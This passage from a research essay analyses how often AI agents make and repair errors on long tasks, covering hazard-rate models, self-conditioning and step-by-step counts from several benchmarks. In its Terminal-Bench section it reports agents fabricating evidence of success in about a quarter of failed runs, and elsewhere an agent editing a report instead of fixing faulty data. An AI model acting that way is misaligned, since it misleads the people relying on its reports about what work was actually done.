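The good fit of Ord's model is not evidence that agents recover poorly. The hazard rate per step is the rate of unrepaired errors, e × (1 − r) in the recovery formula, where e is the error rate and r the recovery rate. Consider three agents:

- one makes an error at 1% of steps and never repairs any
- one makes an error at 2% of steps and repairs half
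- one makes an error at 10% of steps and repairs 90%

All three have a hazard rate of 1% per step and a step horizon of about 69. Their success rates are the same on tasks of every length, so their 80% horizons are the same. Testing them on more tasks would measure e × (1 − r) more precisely but would not separate e from r.

Repairs that take several steps hardly change this. In the three-state model from Wang and colleagues, with a 50% chance of repair per step, the share of surviving runs that fail at each step rises at first, then settles near 0.26% within about six steps. A model of an agent that makes an error at 0.26% of steps and repairs none would fit the survival curve almost perfectly, even though the agent in this example makes more than ten times as many errors and repairs most of them.

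The same ambiguity affects the trend over time. If a series of models never repairs an error, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25% doubles the horizon twice. If the models instead make an error at 10% of steps throughout, raising the recovery rate from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5% also doubles the horizon twice, and METR's chart would look the same in either case.

If tasks are similar in difficulty, a constant hazard rate means that an agent's error rate cannot rise during a task unless its recovery rate rises enough to compensate. But this concerns change within a task, while the accuracy view concerns change between generations of models. Agents could repair most of their errors and the accuracy view could still be right, because a recovery rate that stays constant between generations does not change the pace of growth. Testing the view requires knowing whether the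 recovery rate has risen between generations.

### Measurements that could tell them apart

The most direct test would count errors and repairs in the runs of successive models on the same tasks. *When to Intervene?* provides part of this test. Its annotators found 1,202 errors in runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and the agents repaired 659 (54.8%). On tasks that both models attempted, the share of errors repaired was 20.6 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the older Claude 3.7. If the older model had repaired 45%, for example, a rise of that size would add about two-thirds of a doubling to the step horizon. This suggests that recovery can improve between generations, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish a trend.

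Steps are hard to count because errors make runs longer. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, and note that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into one of 80. Dividing errors by the length of such a run would make the agent look more accurate per step than it is. The calculation therefore needs a measure of task length that doesn't depend on the agent's errors.

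Even step-by-step records can hide recovery if the scoring is too rigid. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave small and mid-sized open models chains of up to eight tool calls, in which each call used the result of the one before. They first marked every call against a fixed list of correct values. In all 580 cases where a wrong step was followed by another step, the next step was also marked wrong. This result doesn't show whether the models could recover, because after one wrong call they had no way to work out the value on the list. The researchers point out that a model that corrects itself 20% of the time and one that never does would produce identical data under this scoring.

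They propose two remedies. The first is to test each step twice, once after a correct history and once after the model's own. For Llama 3.1 8B on six-call chains, accuracy was 57% with a correct history and 18% with its own. The 57% figure estimates step accuracy as defined here, which excludes the effect of earlier errors. The second remedy is to mark a step as right if it continues correctly from the value the model holds, even if that value is wrong. Under the rigid scoring, being in a wrong state appeared to reduce accuracy by 100%. Under the new scoring, the reduction was 15% for one model and 32% for another. This remedy separates new errors from inherited ones, but it does not measure the recovery rate, because continuing correctly from a wrong value does not repair the error.

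Researchers can compare recovery between models by giving them the same errors to repair. Otherwise, a more accurate model would face a different and perhaps harder set. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error, then had 12 models continue from them. They checked separately whether the model had fixed the error and whether it had completed the task. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Counting every successful run that contains an error as a recovery would therefore overstate how often models recover.

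An easier measurement is to score an agent's work before and after it receives feedback. *ExecCritic* (2026) did this for a coding agent trained in two ways. When trained on feedback from automatically generated tests, the agent solved 67.6% of problems in its first drafts and 70.9% after testing and revision. When trained on feedback from the benchmark's own tests, it solved 68.3% and 72.6%. The second method improved the final result by 1.7 points, 0.7 from better first drafts and 1.0 from better revision, though first drafts still accounted for most of the problems solved. Comparing the same two scores across successive generations of models would show how much of their progress came from better first drafts and how much from better revision, but it would miss errors that an agent made and fixed while writing its first draft.

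## The view that errors breed errors faster than agents repair them

The pessimistic view rejects the assumption behind p^N that errors are independent. An agent that has gone wrong works from a false picture of its task, and its mistakes stay in its context, the text the model reads before each action. If both make further mistakes more likely, errors can multiply over a long run. Success should then fall more steeply than p^N, and retrying would help little, because the agent would attempt repairs when it is most prone to error.

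### Planting errors in a running sum

The clearest evidence comes from a version of the dictionary task in which Sinha and colleagues gave the model one word per turn and had it report the new running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

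The fall in accuracy from turn to turn could come from the longer context or from the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured how often the model got turn 100 right. Because they scored only the update from the previous total, a planted error did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

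With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The history was equally long in each case, so the extra fall must come from the errors in it, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the researchers planted more errors in it. A possible reason is that training teaches language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

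Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, showed little self-conditioning. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Gemma3 models, which are not thinking models, still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken a model's tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn more independently. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they presumably added up the words again from the beginning.

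### Signs of the same pattern in agents

A running sum is much simpler than an agent's work, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. These are rough estimates, since the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, and an agent may also do that because it doesn't know what else to try.

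In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) measured how much one deviation raises the chance of another in Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday and professional tasks that agents carry out with 604 software tools. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee defined a task's usual path as the set of tools used in more than half of its successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. The analysis covered tasks that the same model completed on some attempts and failed on others. After a call to a tool outside the usual path, the chance that the next call would also be outside it rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

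In some runs, errors do lead to more errors. In one task, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on the code-hosting site GitHub. It finished one attempt in six steps. In another attempt, it made the same first five choices, then picked a different tool for fetching a web page, made 32 more off-path calls and never wrote the file the task required.

But the average effect is too small to make deviations multiply. After an off-path call, the next call is off the path about 41% of the time, so the agent is more likely to return to the path than to stay off it. If each call depends only on the one before it, the 22.7-point increase shrinks to about 5 points one call later and about 1 point after that. One off-path call then leads to roughly 0.3 additional ones in total. For deviations to grow without limit, each would have to cause at least one more directly.

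An off-path call may also be valid. An agent that chooses an unusual but suitable tool may need to call it several times in a row, which would produce the same statistical pattern. The effect was nearly as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points). Lee also found that staying on the usual path mattered less on longer tasks, whereas the pessimistic view would predict that it matters more. Lee suggests that longer tasks give agents more chances to correct course.

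An older result has a similar ambiguity. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, tested an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 software problems. Their scaffold rejected any edit that introduced a serious syntax error and told the agent what was wrong. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejected edit the chance was only 57.2%. (Success here means an edit that the scaffold accepted, whether or not it fixed the bug.)

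The drop could come from differences in difficulty between edits rather than from one failure causing another. Suppose two-thirds of edits are easy and always succeed on the first attempt. Each attempt at the others has a one-in-three chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, and after each failed attempt the agent has a one-in-five chance of giving up. Then 90.5% of all edits eventually succeed, compared with 57% of those that fail once, even though no failure makes another more likely. Yang and colleagues also found that the chance of recovery kept falling with each further failure, which a wider range of difficulty would explain.

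Agents can still get stuck. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a SWE-agent run that tried and failed 183 times to replace text in the same file before reaching its cost limit. Weaker models had more editing failures than stronger ones such as Claude 4.

One cause of such loops may be copying. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six small models were to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Given four candidate actions, the models put a probability of 0.06 on the failing call before trying it and 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the context. Most of the increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The call's exact wording accounted for 83% of the effect, so misreading the error message was not the main problem. But the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters,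 and leading models may not behave this way.

Failed runs also suggest that agents miss many chances to repair their errors. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors that caused these failures occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, and no response removed the wrong state. The sample excludes runs that agents rescued, so it cannot be used to calculate a recovery rate.

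### Whether correlated errors make success fall faster

It seems natural to conclude that if errors come in clusters, agents will complete fewer long tasks than independent errors would allow. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue along these lines. They let each step fail independently with probability ε and write that the variance of success after T steps scales as

ε × T × (1 − ε)^(T−1)

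They add that errors are positively correlated in practice because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". They expect this correlation to raise variance further and faster, and cite it as a reason to expect reliability to fall more than in proportion to task length.

The derivation does not support that expectation. Its expression is the probability of exactly one error in T steps. If any error means failure, the chance of success is s = (1 − ε)^T, and the variance of the outcome is s × (1 − s). At a 1% error rate, this variance peaks at about 69 steps, where s is one half, while the derivation's expression peaks at about 100. The larger problem is that higher variance does not mean less success, because variance measures how much outcomes differ.

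If the overall error rate stays fixed, positive correlation actually makes clean runs more common. For two steps with the same error rate ε and a correlation of ρ between their errors,

chance of no error = (1 − ε)² + ρ × ε × (1 − ε)

The first term is the result for independent errors, and the second is positive whenever ρ is. With a 10% error rate at each step, 81% of runs have no errors if errors are independent. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 85.5%, and perfect correlation raises it to 90%, because both steps then fail in the same 10% of runs. The average number of errors is 0.2 per run in all three cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs.

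The same happens on long tasks when a confused agent stays confused. Suppose 1% of all steps are errors, but the error rate is 50% directly after an error. To keep the average at 1%, the rate after a correct step must be about 0.5%. About 60% of 100-step runs would then have no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

Khanal and colleagues are partly right. Correlation increases the variance of the number of errors. In the two-step example, perfect correlation doubles it from 0.18 to 0.36. Runs that go wrong therefore contain more errors and may be harder to save. Reliability also fell with length in some of their tests of ten open models. The average share of a software task that agents completed fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These scores give partial credit, so they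 can't be compared directly with p^N, and they don't show whether correlation caused the fall.

Unlike these examples, self-conditioning raises the average error rate. It leaves the rate before the first error unchanged and raises it afterwards. If the rate is 1% per step but 50% directly after an error, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%. The average error rate rises to about 2%, however, and using that average in the formula would give a chance of only 14%.

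The chance of a clean run is the product of its step accuracies, which by definition cover only steps with no error before them. Errors after the first therefore cannot make clean runs rarer. A longer context can make them rarer, as it did for the smaller models with error-free histories. A correct but clumsy step can also do so by making the next step harder, and some of Lee's off-path calls may have been steps of this kind.

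Self-conditioning does not affect the score in a closed-form deduction where any error ruins the answer. An agent that can recover succeeds in all its runs without errors and in some of its runs with errors. Further errors matter only in the runs that already have one, where they make the agent less likely to repair everything in time, so the pessimistic view is a claim about the recovery rate.

### How much recovery the later errors can undo

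A small extension of the recovery formula gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an agent repairs any one error with probability r, but each error also has a probability c of causing another before the agent repairs it. The agent then has to repair the second error too, and the second may cause a third. Let R be the chance that it repairs the whole chain. The agent must repair the first error, and either no second error follows or it repairs everything that does:

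R = r × (1 − c + c × R)

Solving for R gives r(1 − c) / (1 − rc). This is the recovery rate that belongs in the earlier formula, so the step horizon becomes

step horizon ≈ 0.693 × (1 − rc) / (e × (1 − r))

where e is the rate of first errors. For an agent with a 1% error rate that repairs 90% of single errors, the results are as follows.

| Chance that an error causes another (c) | Chance of repairing the whole chain (R) | Step horizon |
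|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 693 |
| 25% | 87% | 537 |
| 50% | 82% | 381 |
| 90% | 47% | 132 |
| 100% | 0% | 69 |

In the last row, every error causes another, so the agent never catches up. Its horizon is 69 steps, the same as for an agent that repairs nothing. Cascading errors can cancel the whole benefit of recovery, but they can't push success below p^N. If errors behaved like the off-path calls in Toolathlon, with c at about 23%, the horizon would be about a fifth shorter than without cascades.

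Self-conditioning could do more harm than the model predicts. After an agent corrects a file, the record of its mistake can stay in the context and may cause new errors, an effect the model leaves out.

Data from computer-use and web agents provide some evidence against this view. In *When to Intervene?*, agents repaired 51.7% of annotated errors overall and 56.8% of those that occurred after they had already repaired an earlier one. When the later error was of the same type as the earlier one, they repaired 76.0%, which implies a rate of about 47% for errors of other types. The same-type rate may be higher because agents learn from the first repair, or because some types of error are both common and easy to fix. Runs with an earlier repair may also come from better models. The comparison covers only errors that follow a successful repair, so it provides little evidence about agents still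 stuck in their first mistake.

### Replies from thinking models and cleaner contexts

The main reply to the pessimistic view is that self-conditioning was a weakness of models that answered without reasoning first. Leading agents now run on models that reason before they act, including relatives of those that added up hundreds or thousands of numbers in a single turn. If such models are not influenced by the mistakes in their history, an earlier error no longer makes the next one more likely through copying.

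This reply is only partly convincing. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of planted errors on thinking models from only one family. Every number needed for the correct total was still in the context, so a model could ignore its earlier answers and start again. An agent that has overwritten a file or sent a message cannot undo the consequences by ignoring its earlier steps. Thinking also did not make the models reliable checkers. When the researchers told them to verify the previous total at every turn, the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

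Another reply is to remove the errors from the context. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it kept the running sum correct for longer. This worked because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. On a subset of 300 real software problems, Yang and colleagues' agent solved 18% when the scaffold shortened all but the last five outputs from the computer, and 15% when it kept the full history. But shortening removed all kinds of old text, so the gain may not have come from hiding errors.

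Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends always clearing the context before a new attempt. The evidence is a company's report that its coding agent solved 76.1% of problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context and, assuming eight steps per attempt, estimates that they raised the error rate per step by a factor of 7.1, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

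The model fits the data almost perfectly, but it has two unknown error rates and only two success rates to fit. A simpler explanation is that some problems are too hard for the agent on any attempt. Yang also reports even larger gaps for agents that started each attempt afresh. One solved 49.5% of problems within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if the attempts were independent. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, which could explain the first gap equally well.

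In Gumaan's experiments, deleting a failed attempt from the context multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6 and did not change how many tasks the models completed. Deletion restored the context that had led to the failed call, so a model that always picks the most likely action picked the same one again. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not reduce repetition either. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase in the tendency to repeat it. The description kept the information about the error without giving the model the text to copy.

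A clean restart has a similar limit when the error lies in the agent's plan. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

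## How often successful runs contain corrected errors

If agents complete tasks mainly by repairing errors rather than avoiding them, most successful runs should contain at least one error that the agent fixed. Several groups investigated this in 2026 by reading the records of runs step by step. They found errors in 37% to 78% of successful runs, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each group counted as an error.

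### Successful runs on Terminal-Bench

The most direct count comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used Terminal-Bench. Agents in this benchmark type commands into a computer's terminal to complete tasks such as repairing a code repository or setting up a web server. The tests check only the computer's final state, so a run can contain ten repaired errors and still pass.

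Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the tasks in three different scaffolds. The researchers kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations of model and scaffold had attempted. After they removed runs that broke down for technical reasons, 1,794 runs remained, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Agents succeeded in 610 runs and failed in 1,184. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and human annotators read the full record and decided every label.

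In 71% of the successful runs on these tasks (about 433), the agent made at least one error and recovered. The other 29% (about 177) contained no observable mistake.

Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should stop and rethink its diagnosis when a repair takes many steps. But a long repair may reflect a hard problem rather than cause the failure. The paper cites a study of 9,374 runs in which the link between long runs and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

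A visible sign of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. The agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. The 92% presumably covers only the successful runs that had a sign, since just 74% did. These figures suggest that agents fail more from not acting on feedback than from not receiving it.

The comparison is uneven, though. For failed runs, it counts only responses before the point of no return, which typically came around step 12, while for successful runs it counts responses at any step. Many of the successful runs also succeeded partly because the agent responded to a signal, so some difference between the groups was inevitable.

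### When errors become visible

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which eventually caused the failure; lock-in, the step after which the agent did not recover; and the first visible sign that something was wrong. These points occurred at median steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. About 39% of decisive errors left no time for a repair, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

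In one of the failed runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it searched for the repository and tried to enter it with `cd`, the command that changes the current directory. The command failed without printing anything. Because `cd` also prints nothing when it works, the agent continued as if it were in the right place and wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished site to the repository and the command failed because the current directory was not in one.

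Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6 of this run, 17 steps before the message. The agent could have discovered the error at step 3 by printing the current directory. It might also have been able to move the finished pages at step 23. The researchers use "unrecoverable" to mean that they observed no recovery, not that recovery was impossible.

Failures like this one, in which the agent could have checked but didn't, were common. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to ignoring, forgetting or misreading information available to the agent, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The largest cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. One agent learned that `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, so it created the folder somewhere else.

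Such errors are also hard for an outside observer to catch. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs without knowing how they ended, it identified only 18.2% of those already past lock-in. Giving it the task's requirements raised this to 28.8%.

In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of the steps after lock-in repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. In 26%, it fabricated evidence of success at some point. A repair attempt is therefore a poor sign of recovery, and anyone counting recoveries has to check that the error is gone.

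### Errors and repairs on desktop and web tasks

*When to Intervene?* applies this stricter test. Its dataset, ReInBench, covers 1,259 runs, with three models working on desktop tasks and GPT-5 on web tasks. The paper counts individual errors and includes failed runs as well as successful ones. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. Each error's label includes a condition that the run's record must meet for the error to be gone, and the error counts as repaired from the first step that meets it.

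Agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors (51.7%). The 32.8% repair rate for web tasks may be too low, because the web records contained no screenshots and some repairs may not appear in them. The web runs also used a different model and scaffold from the desktop runs, so the difference between the web and desktop rates does not show that web errors are harder to repair.

In one web run, an agent looking up flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed the airport code there. It noticed the mistake at the next step and later reopened the airline's page to continue. But in 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent never visibly recognised the error. The paper's example is an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after it has the information it needs, then picks the right product and moves on, with no sign that it recognised the loop. If only errors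 that agents visibly recognised counted as repaired, the overall rate would be 39.4%.

The desktop rates were 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.0 compared with 1.9), so it improved in both accuracy and recovery. The models often recovered fully on different tasks. Among shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8%, and just one did so on 52.9%. Recovery seems to depend heavily on the particular error an agent makes.

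Repairs were also linked to success. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none. Partial repair may have done no better than no repair because a run with only some errors repaired must contain at least two errors, while a run with none repaired may contain just one.

An unrepaired error does not always make a run fail, since 20.6% of the runs in which the agent repaired none of the labelled errors still succeeded. Of the runs in which the agent repaired every labelled error, 40% failed. The annotators may have missed some errors, or the repairs may have used up the agent's time. Agents also sometimes reverse their repairs. In tests by Dokme and colleagues, agents corrected an inherited error in 84 runs and later reversed the correction in 13 of them. ReInBench counts an error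 that returns after a repair as a new one.

### Counts from other kinds of agents

Deep-research agents search the web, compare sources and write an answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds for *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* They divided each run into stretches of work with a single goal, such as checking a source. Language models proposed which stretches contained errors, and human experts made the final decisions.

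The researchers found an error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. They counted mistaken or unsupported judgments that affected the path to the answer, but excluded mistakes from which the agent recovered. In one failed run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about its players. It settled on a likely match too early, then used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. A successful run can contain the same kind of unsupported step and still reach the right answer. The 36.9% therefore consists mainly of runs with errors that turned out to be harmless. Successful runs whose only errors were corrected would add to that share.

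Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, classified the successes of Qwen3-8B, a small model they trained to imitate a stronger agent. They trained four versions on different amounts of each example run and tested each eight times per task on Terminal-Bench. They called a success reactive if a problem occurred and the agent fixed it, and proactive if the agent avoided the problem.

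Of the successes classified by hand on 36 tasks, 39% to 44% were reactive, depending on the version. On a web-scraping task, the version trained on the shortest examples never recovered after seeing the bug. It either dismissed the bug as acceptable or edited the final report instead of the faulty data. The version trained on the longest examples succeeded five times, four of them through repairs.

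*ReflectPO* tested the same small model, without the extra training, on two benchmarks in which agents call software tools over several turns. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged every step and decided whether the agent later recovered. These tests produced the 18.7% recovery rate mentioned earlier. The agent made at least one error in 83.7% of runs and corrected all of its errors in only 14.2% of those.

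In an example from the same paper, the agent caught a silent error. It had to set a budget equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It converted the amount to dollars correctly but entered 20,000 as the limit, and the software accepted the number without an error message. When the agent reviewed its work, it noticed that it had used the wrong currency and changed the limit to $2,857.14.

The most recent models in these counts played reconstructed missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 900 runs by six models and looked by hand for the first error that mattered to the task, which they could identify and categorise in 565 runs. In a typical error, the model turned the wheel too late and left the road. After the error, GPT-6-Astra was making progress again within ten decisions in 65.7% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 49.3%, compared with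 21.6% to 25.6% for the other four models.

| Source | Agents and tasks | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Seven models, terminal tasks | Successful runs with at least one error and a recovery | 71% |
| Dang and colleagues, by hand | Trained Qwen3-8B, terminal tasks | Successful runs in which a problem occurred and the agent fixed it | 39–44% |
| Dang and colleagues, automatic | The same agents on all tasks | Successful runs with any error message | 74–78% |
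| Wang, Feng and colleagues | Three models, web research | Successful runs with an error that affected the path to the answer, excluding recovered mistakes | 36.9% |
| *When to Intervene?* | Four models, desktop and web tasks | Errors that the agent repaired, in all runs | 51.7% (desktop 54.8%, web 32.8%) |
| *ReflectPO* | Untrained Qwen3-8B, tool use | Erroneous steps from which the agent recovered, in all runs | 18.7% |
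| Chen and colleagues | Six models, game missions | First errors after which the agent was making progress again within ten decisions, in all runs | 65.7% (GPT-6-Astra), 49.3% (GPT-6.1-Sol), 21.6–25.6% (others) |

### Why the counts differ

The two rows from Dang and colleagues describe largely the same successful runs, yet one figure is nearly twice the other. The automatic method searched the terminal's output for signs of trouble, such as "command not found" or "No such file or directory", and classified a run as reactive if it found any. But an agent may run a command just to check whether a program is installed, and if it isn't, the agent gets an error message without having made an error. The automatic method also misses errors that produce no error message.

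Even the hand count includes some repairs of problems that the agent did not cause. One task asks the agent to modernise the build of an old Fortran program. The build has to fail before the agent can fix it, so every success on this task counts as reactive. Running the broken build shows the agent what needs fixing and does not put the work into a wrong state, so it is not an error.

Researchers also differ in whether they separate corrected errors from harmless ones. In the Terminal-Bench figures, 71% of successful runs contained a recovery and the other 29% had no observable mistake, so no run is counted as succeeding with only a harmless, uncorrected error. Both ReInBench and the deep-research runs contain such cases. Either there were none on Terminal-Bench, or the 71% includes runs whose errors never needed correcting.

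Harmless errors seem to be very common in the *ReflectPO* data. On one of the two benchmarks, which consists of customer-service conversations, the judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found no error in 4.0% of runs and fully corrected errors in another 3.2%. If an uncorrected error always caused failure, the agent could have succeeded in at most 7.2% of runs, but its reported success rate was 33.6%. Assuming the runs were comparable, at least three-quarters of its successes contained an error that the judge counted as uncorrected. Either many of those errors were harmless or the judge was too strict.

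The figures also use different units, because some researchers counted runs and others counted errors. A long run has more opportunities for error, so the share of successful runs with a repaired error can be high even when the recovery rate is moderate. Let m be the average number of errors in a task of a given length and r the recovery rate. If errors are independent and every unrepaired error is fatal, the recovery formula gives

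share of successful runs with a repaired error ≈ 1 − exp(−m × r)

If an agent repairs half its errors, 39% of its successful runs would contain a repaired error at an average of one error per task, and 86% would at an average of four. A figure like 71% therefore depends as much on how many errors the agents made as on how well they repaired them.

The method of labelling errors may also have affected the counts. *ReflectPO* relied on a language model alone, while Chen and colleagues identified errors by hand. In most of the other counts, people checked labels that a language model had proposed. This makes large datasets practical, but people who see a proposed label may be inclined to accept it. Zhao and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, with scores of 0.78 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But those scores come from failed runs, so they are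 weak evidence about the reliability of the 71%.

The remaining differences are in the models and the tasks. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters, and its low recovery rate may not carry over to leading models. However, Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a larger collection of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. Newer models do not always recover better. All six models in the game tests are recent, yet the best recovered about three times as often as the weakest. The task also affects which errors can be repaired. A driver who leaves the road can usually steer back, but a researcher who has accepted a wrong fact may never see a sign that it is wrong.

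### How much success depended on repairs

In the Terminal-Bench data, agents succeeded in 610 of 1,794 runs, or 34%. If every error they repaired had been fatal, only the 177 clean runs, about 10% of the total, would have succeeded. By this rough estimate, recovery more than tripled the success rate.

The same figures imply a recovery rate. If all tasks were equally hard and every unrepaired error were fatal, the recovery formula would give the chance of success, and p^N the chance of a run with no errors. Dividing the logarithm of the first by that of the second gives

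1 − r ≈ ln(0.34) / ln(0.099) ≈ 0.47

so the agents would have repaired about 53% of their errors and made about 2.3 errors per task. This is close to the 51.7% that ReInBench found by counting errors directly, though the agreement may be a coincidence, since the tasks and labels were different. The Terminal-Bench tasks also varied in difficulty. Under the same model, this would make the true recovery rate higher than 53%, because the clean runs would come mostly from easy tasks, and the agents would have to repair more errors on the hard ones to reach the same overall success rate.

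The drop from 34% to 10% is an upper bound on what recovery contributed, partly because some of the repaired errors would not have made the run fail. In ReInBench, agents completed 20.6% of the runs in which they repaired no errors. If the same share of the 433 Terminal-Bench runs with repairs had succeeded without them, the success rate without recovery would have been about 15%. This is only a guess, because the errors that agents leave unrepaired may be less serious than those they repair.

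Agents would also behave differently if they could not repair errors. When a failed command is easy to recover from, trying it is often the quickest way to find out whether it works. An agent with only one chance could read the documentation or check the file first. In Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5 seemed to compensate in a similar way by reasoning more. Some errors on Terminal-Bench probably occurred only because they were easy to fix.

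Experiments that restrict feedback avoid this problem, because the agents can adapt. When Lin and colleagues told coding agents not to run tests, the agents' success rate barely fell. Taking away feedback would probably do more harm on Terminal-Bench, because terminal tasks often consist of changing the state of a computer with commands, whereas those agents were fixing bugs, which they could do largely by reading and editing files. Still, the contrast shows how much a count of repaired errors can overstate what agents would lose without feedback.

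Environment feedback can explain even less of the agents' success than recovery as a whole, because agents sometimes find errors without it, as Qwen3-8B did when it corrected the budget. However, the success rate without recovery could be below 10% if the annotators missed repaired errors in some of the 177 runs they considered clean.

### What a better count would need

A better count would separate four kinds of successful run: those with no errors, only corrected errors, only harmless errors, or both corrected and harmless errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) partly does this. It labels each of the agent's steps as right or wrong regardless of how the run ended, so a successful run can include steps labelled wrong. It also records separately whether the agent recovered and whether it detected the mistake itself. Ideally, the annotators would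 not know the outcome, because the same error may look decisive in a failed run but trivial in a successful one.

On tasks with automatic tests, researchers could also check whether a repair was necessary by undoing it in the finished work and running the tests again. If the work still passed, the error was harmless. This would not work for repairs that later steps depend on, but in many cases it would replace an annotator's guess with a measurement.

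The count would then have to cover successive generations of models on the same tasks. Suppose that the Terminal-Bench agents made 2.3 errors per task and repaired 53% of them, as estimated above. If a new generation made half as many errors and repaired the same share, its success rate would rise from 34% to about 58%, and the share of successful runs with a repaired error would fall from 71% to about 46%. If it made just as many errors but left half as many unrepaired, its success rate would also rise to about 58%, but the share of successful runs with a repaired error would rise to about 83%. Researchers could therefore tell from the records of successful runs whether the new generation made fewer errors or repaired more of them.

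The evidence from training experiments is mixed. As Dang and colleagues trained on longer examples, the successes they classified by hand rose from 69 to 96 and the reactive share from 39% to 44%, which suggests a modest improvement in recovery. In *ReflectPO*, a standard form of reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but left the recovery rate almost unchanged. The paper's method, which trains on examples of recovery, raised the rate by a further 2.5 percentage points. These experiments show that training can change either the number of errors or the recovery rate, but because both started from Qwen3-8B, they don't show which has changed more in leading models.

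## Whether recovery holds up on long tasks and hidden errors

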